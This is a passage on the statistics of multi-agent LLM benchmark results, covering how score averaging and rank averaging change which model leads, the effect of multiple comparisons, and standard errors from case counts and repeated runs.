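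The last two columns are not strong evidence that the original scores were about 15 points too high, even though two independent teams got similar, lower results. The agents in the ETI study searched for papers through outside services, so the comparable research score on the common harness is the live-web one, 30.6, not 68.3. The close match on bargaining could also be a coincidence, because many parts of the two set-ups differ.

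Comparisons within the ETI study are more trustworthy because the harness and tasks stay the same. On bargaining, ETI raised Qwen3-8B's score from 59.11 to 60.48, a gain of 1.37 points, or 0.07 of a rating point if the scale is the original one. Abdurahman and colleagues report this gain as statistically significant over 100 runs. But their main table contains 40 comparisons with a baseline, and at a 5% threshold about two would be significant by chance even if ETI did nothing. Many more than two were significant, so ETI probably has some effect, though this particular gain might still be due to chance. The improvement on Werewolf was much larger, from 43.28 to 55.75.

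ETI did not help in every case. GPT-4o-mini's coordination score on bargaining fell from 77.48 to 70.12 when it wrote the profiles itself, and to 69.65 when Qwen3-8B wrote them.

### What averaging does

The choice of tasks can decide which model comes first. GPT-4o-mini's overall lead over Llama-3.1-70B in the original results, which depends on Minecraft, is 4.72 points (52.73 to 48.01). This is how each scenario contributes to it:

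| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini's lead | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.33 | 0.56 |
| Minecraft | 33.39 | 5.57 |
| Database | −8.00 | −1.33 |
| Coding | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Bargaining | 2.34 | 0.39 |
| Werewolf | −5.76 | −0.96 |

(These figures and the ones below are calculations from the published scores.)

Without Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B leads 57.57 to 56.55. It could be reasonable to leave Minecraft out when choosing agents for office work, or to keep it in if reliable tool calls matter.

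A simple average weights every scenario equally, but scenarios with widely spread scores have more influence. Moving from last place to first adds only 0.47 points to a model's average in bargaining, where the best and worst scores are 2.80 points apart, but 5.57 points in Minecraft.

Averaging the models' ranks avoids this. Among the five models, GPT-4o-mini has an average rank of 1.75 and Llama-3.1-70B has 2.83. Without Minecraft, GPT-4o-mini still leads by 1.90 to 2.40, so the two methods put different models ahead. However, ranks treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30, and several of the leads here may be due to chance.

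### How much could be luck

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 independent cases. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 points.

On a benchmark of about 50 independent cases, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each case would score within about 14 points of 50% in 19 out of 20 attempts. The standard error of its score would be about 7 points, compared with 5 points for 100 cases and almost 18 for eight, the number of tasks in each category of *MAC-Bench*.

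The error is larger for a difference between two models' scores. If each model takes a separate set of 50 cases, the error is about 10 points, more than Llama-3.1-70B's 8-point lead over GPT-4o-mini in the original database results. Testing both models on the same cases usually reduces the error, because a set with unusually hard cases lowers both scores. To calculate this smaller error, readers need each model's result on every case, not just the two averages.

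Running each case several times also helps, but how much it helps depends on the question. If a model has a 90% chance of success on 25 of the 50 cases and a 10% chance on the others, its expected accuracy is still 50%.

| Runs per case | Standard error for these 50 cases | Standard error for all cases of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 6.0 points |
| 16 | 1.1 points | 5.8 points |

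Repeating these 50 cases averages out the luck of individual runs, so the score for them becomes more exact. New cases are better for checking whether the designers happened to choose easy ones, which repetition can't show. Two hundred runs on 200 different cases would have a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 6.0 for four runs on each of the same 50.

Repeated runs can also distinguish a model that solves the same half of the cases every time from one that solves each case half the time, though both have 50% accuracy. A company could give the first model only the jobs it handles well. It might run the second several times on each job and keep the successful attempt, provided it could recognise success.

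*UniACE* seems to have repeated its database runs, because all six scores in its database column are multiples of a third of a point, as they would be if each of 100 cases ran three times. MASEval runs each task once by default, and *MAC-Bench* ran each combination of system, model and task once.

The 50 database cases of Zhu and colleagues may give less information than 50 independent cases would, because they share only ten databases. An agent that misunderstands one database's structure may fail all five cases that use it. If a model always diagnosed either all of a database's faults or none, the test would in effect have ten cases, and the score's standard error would be 16 points instead of 7.
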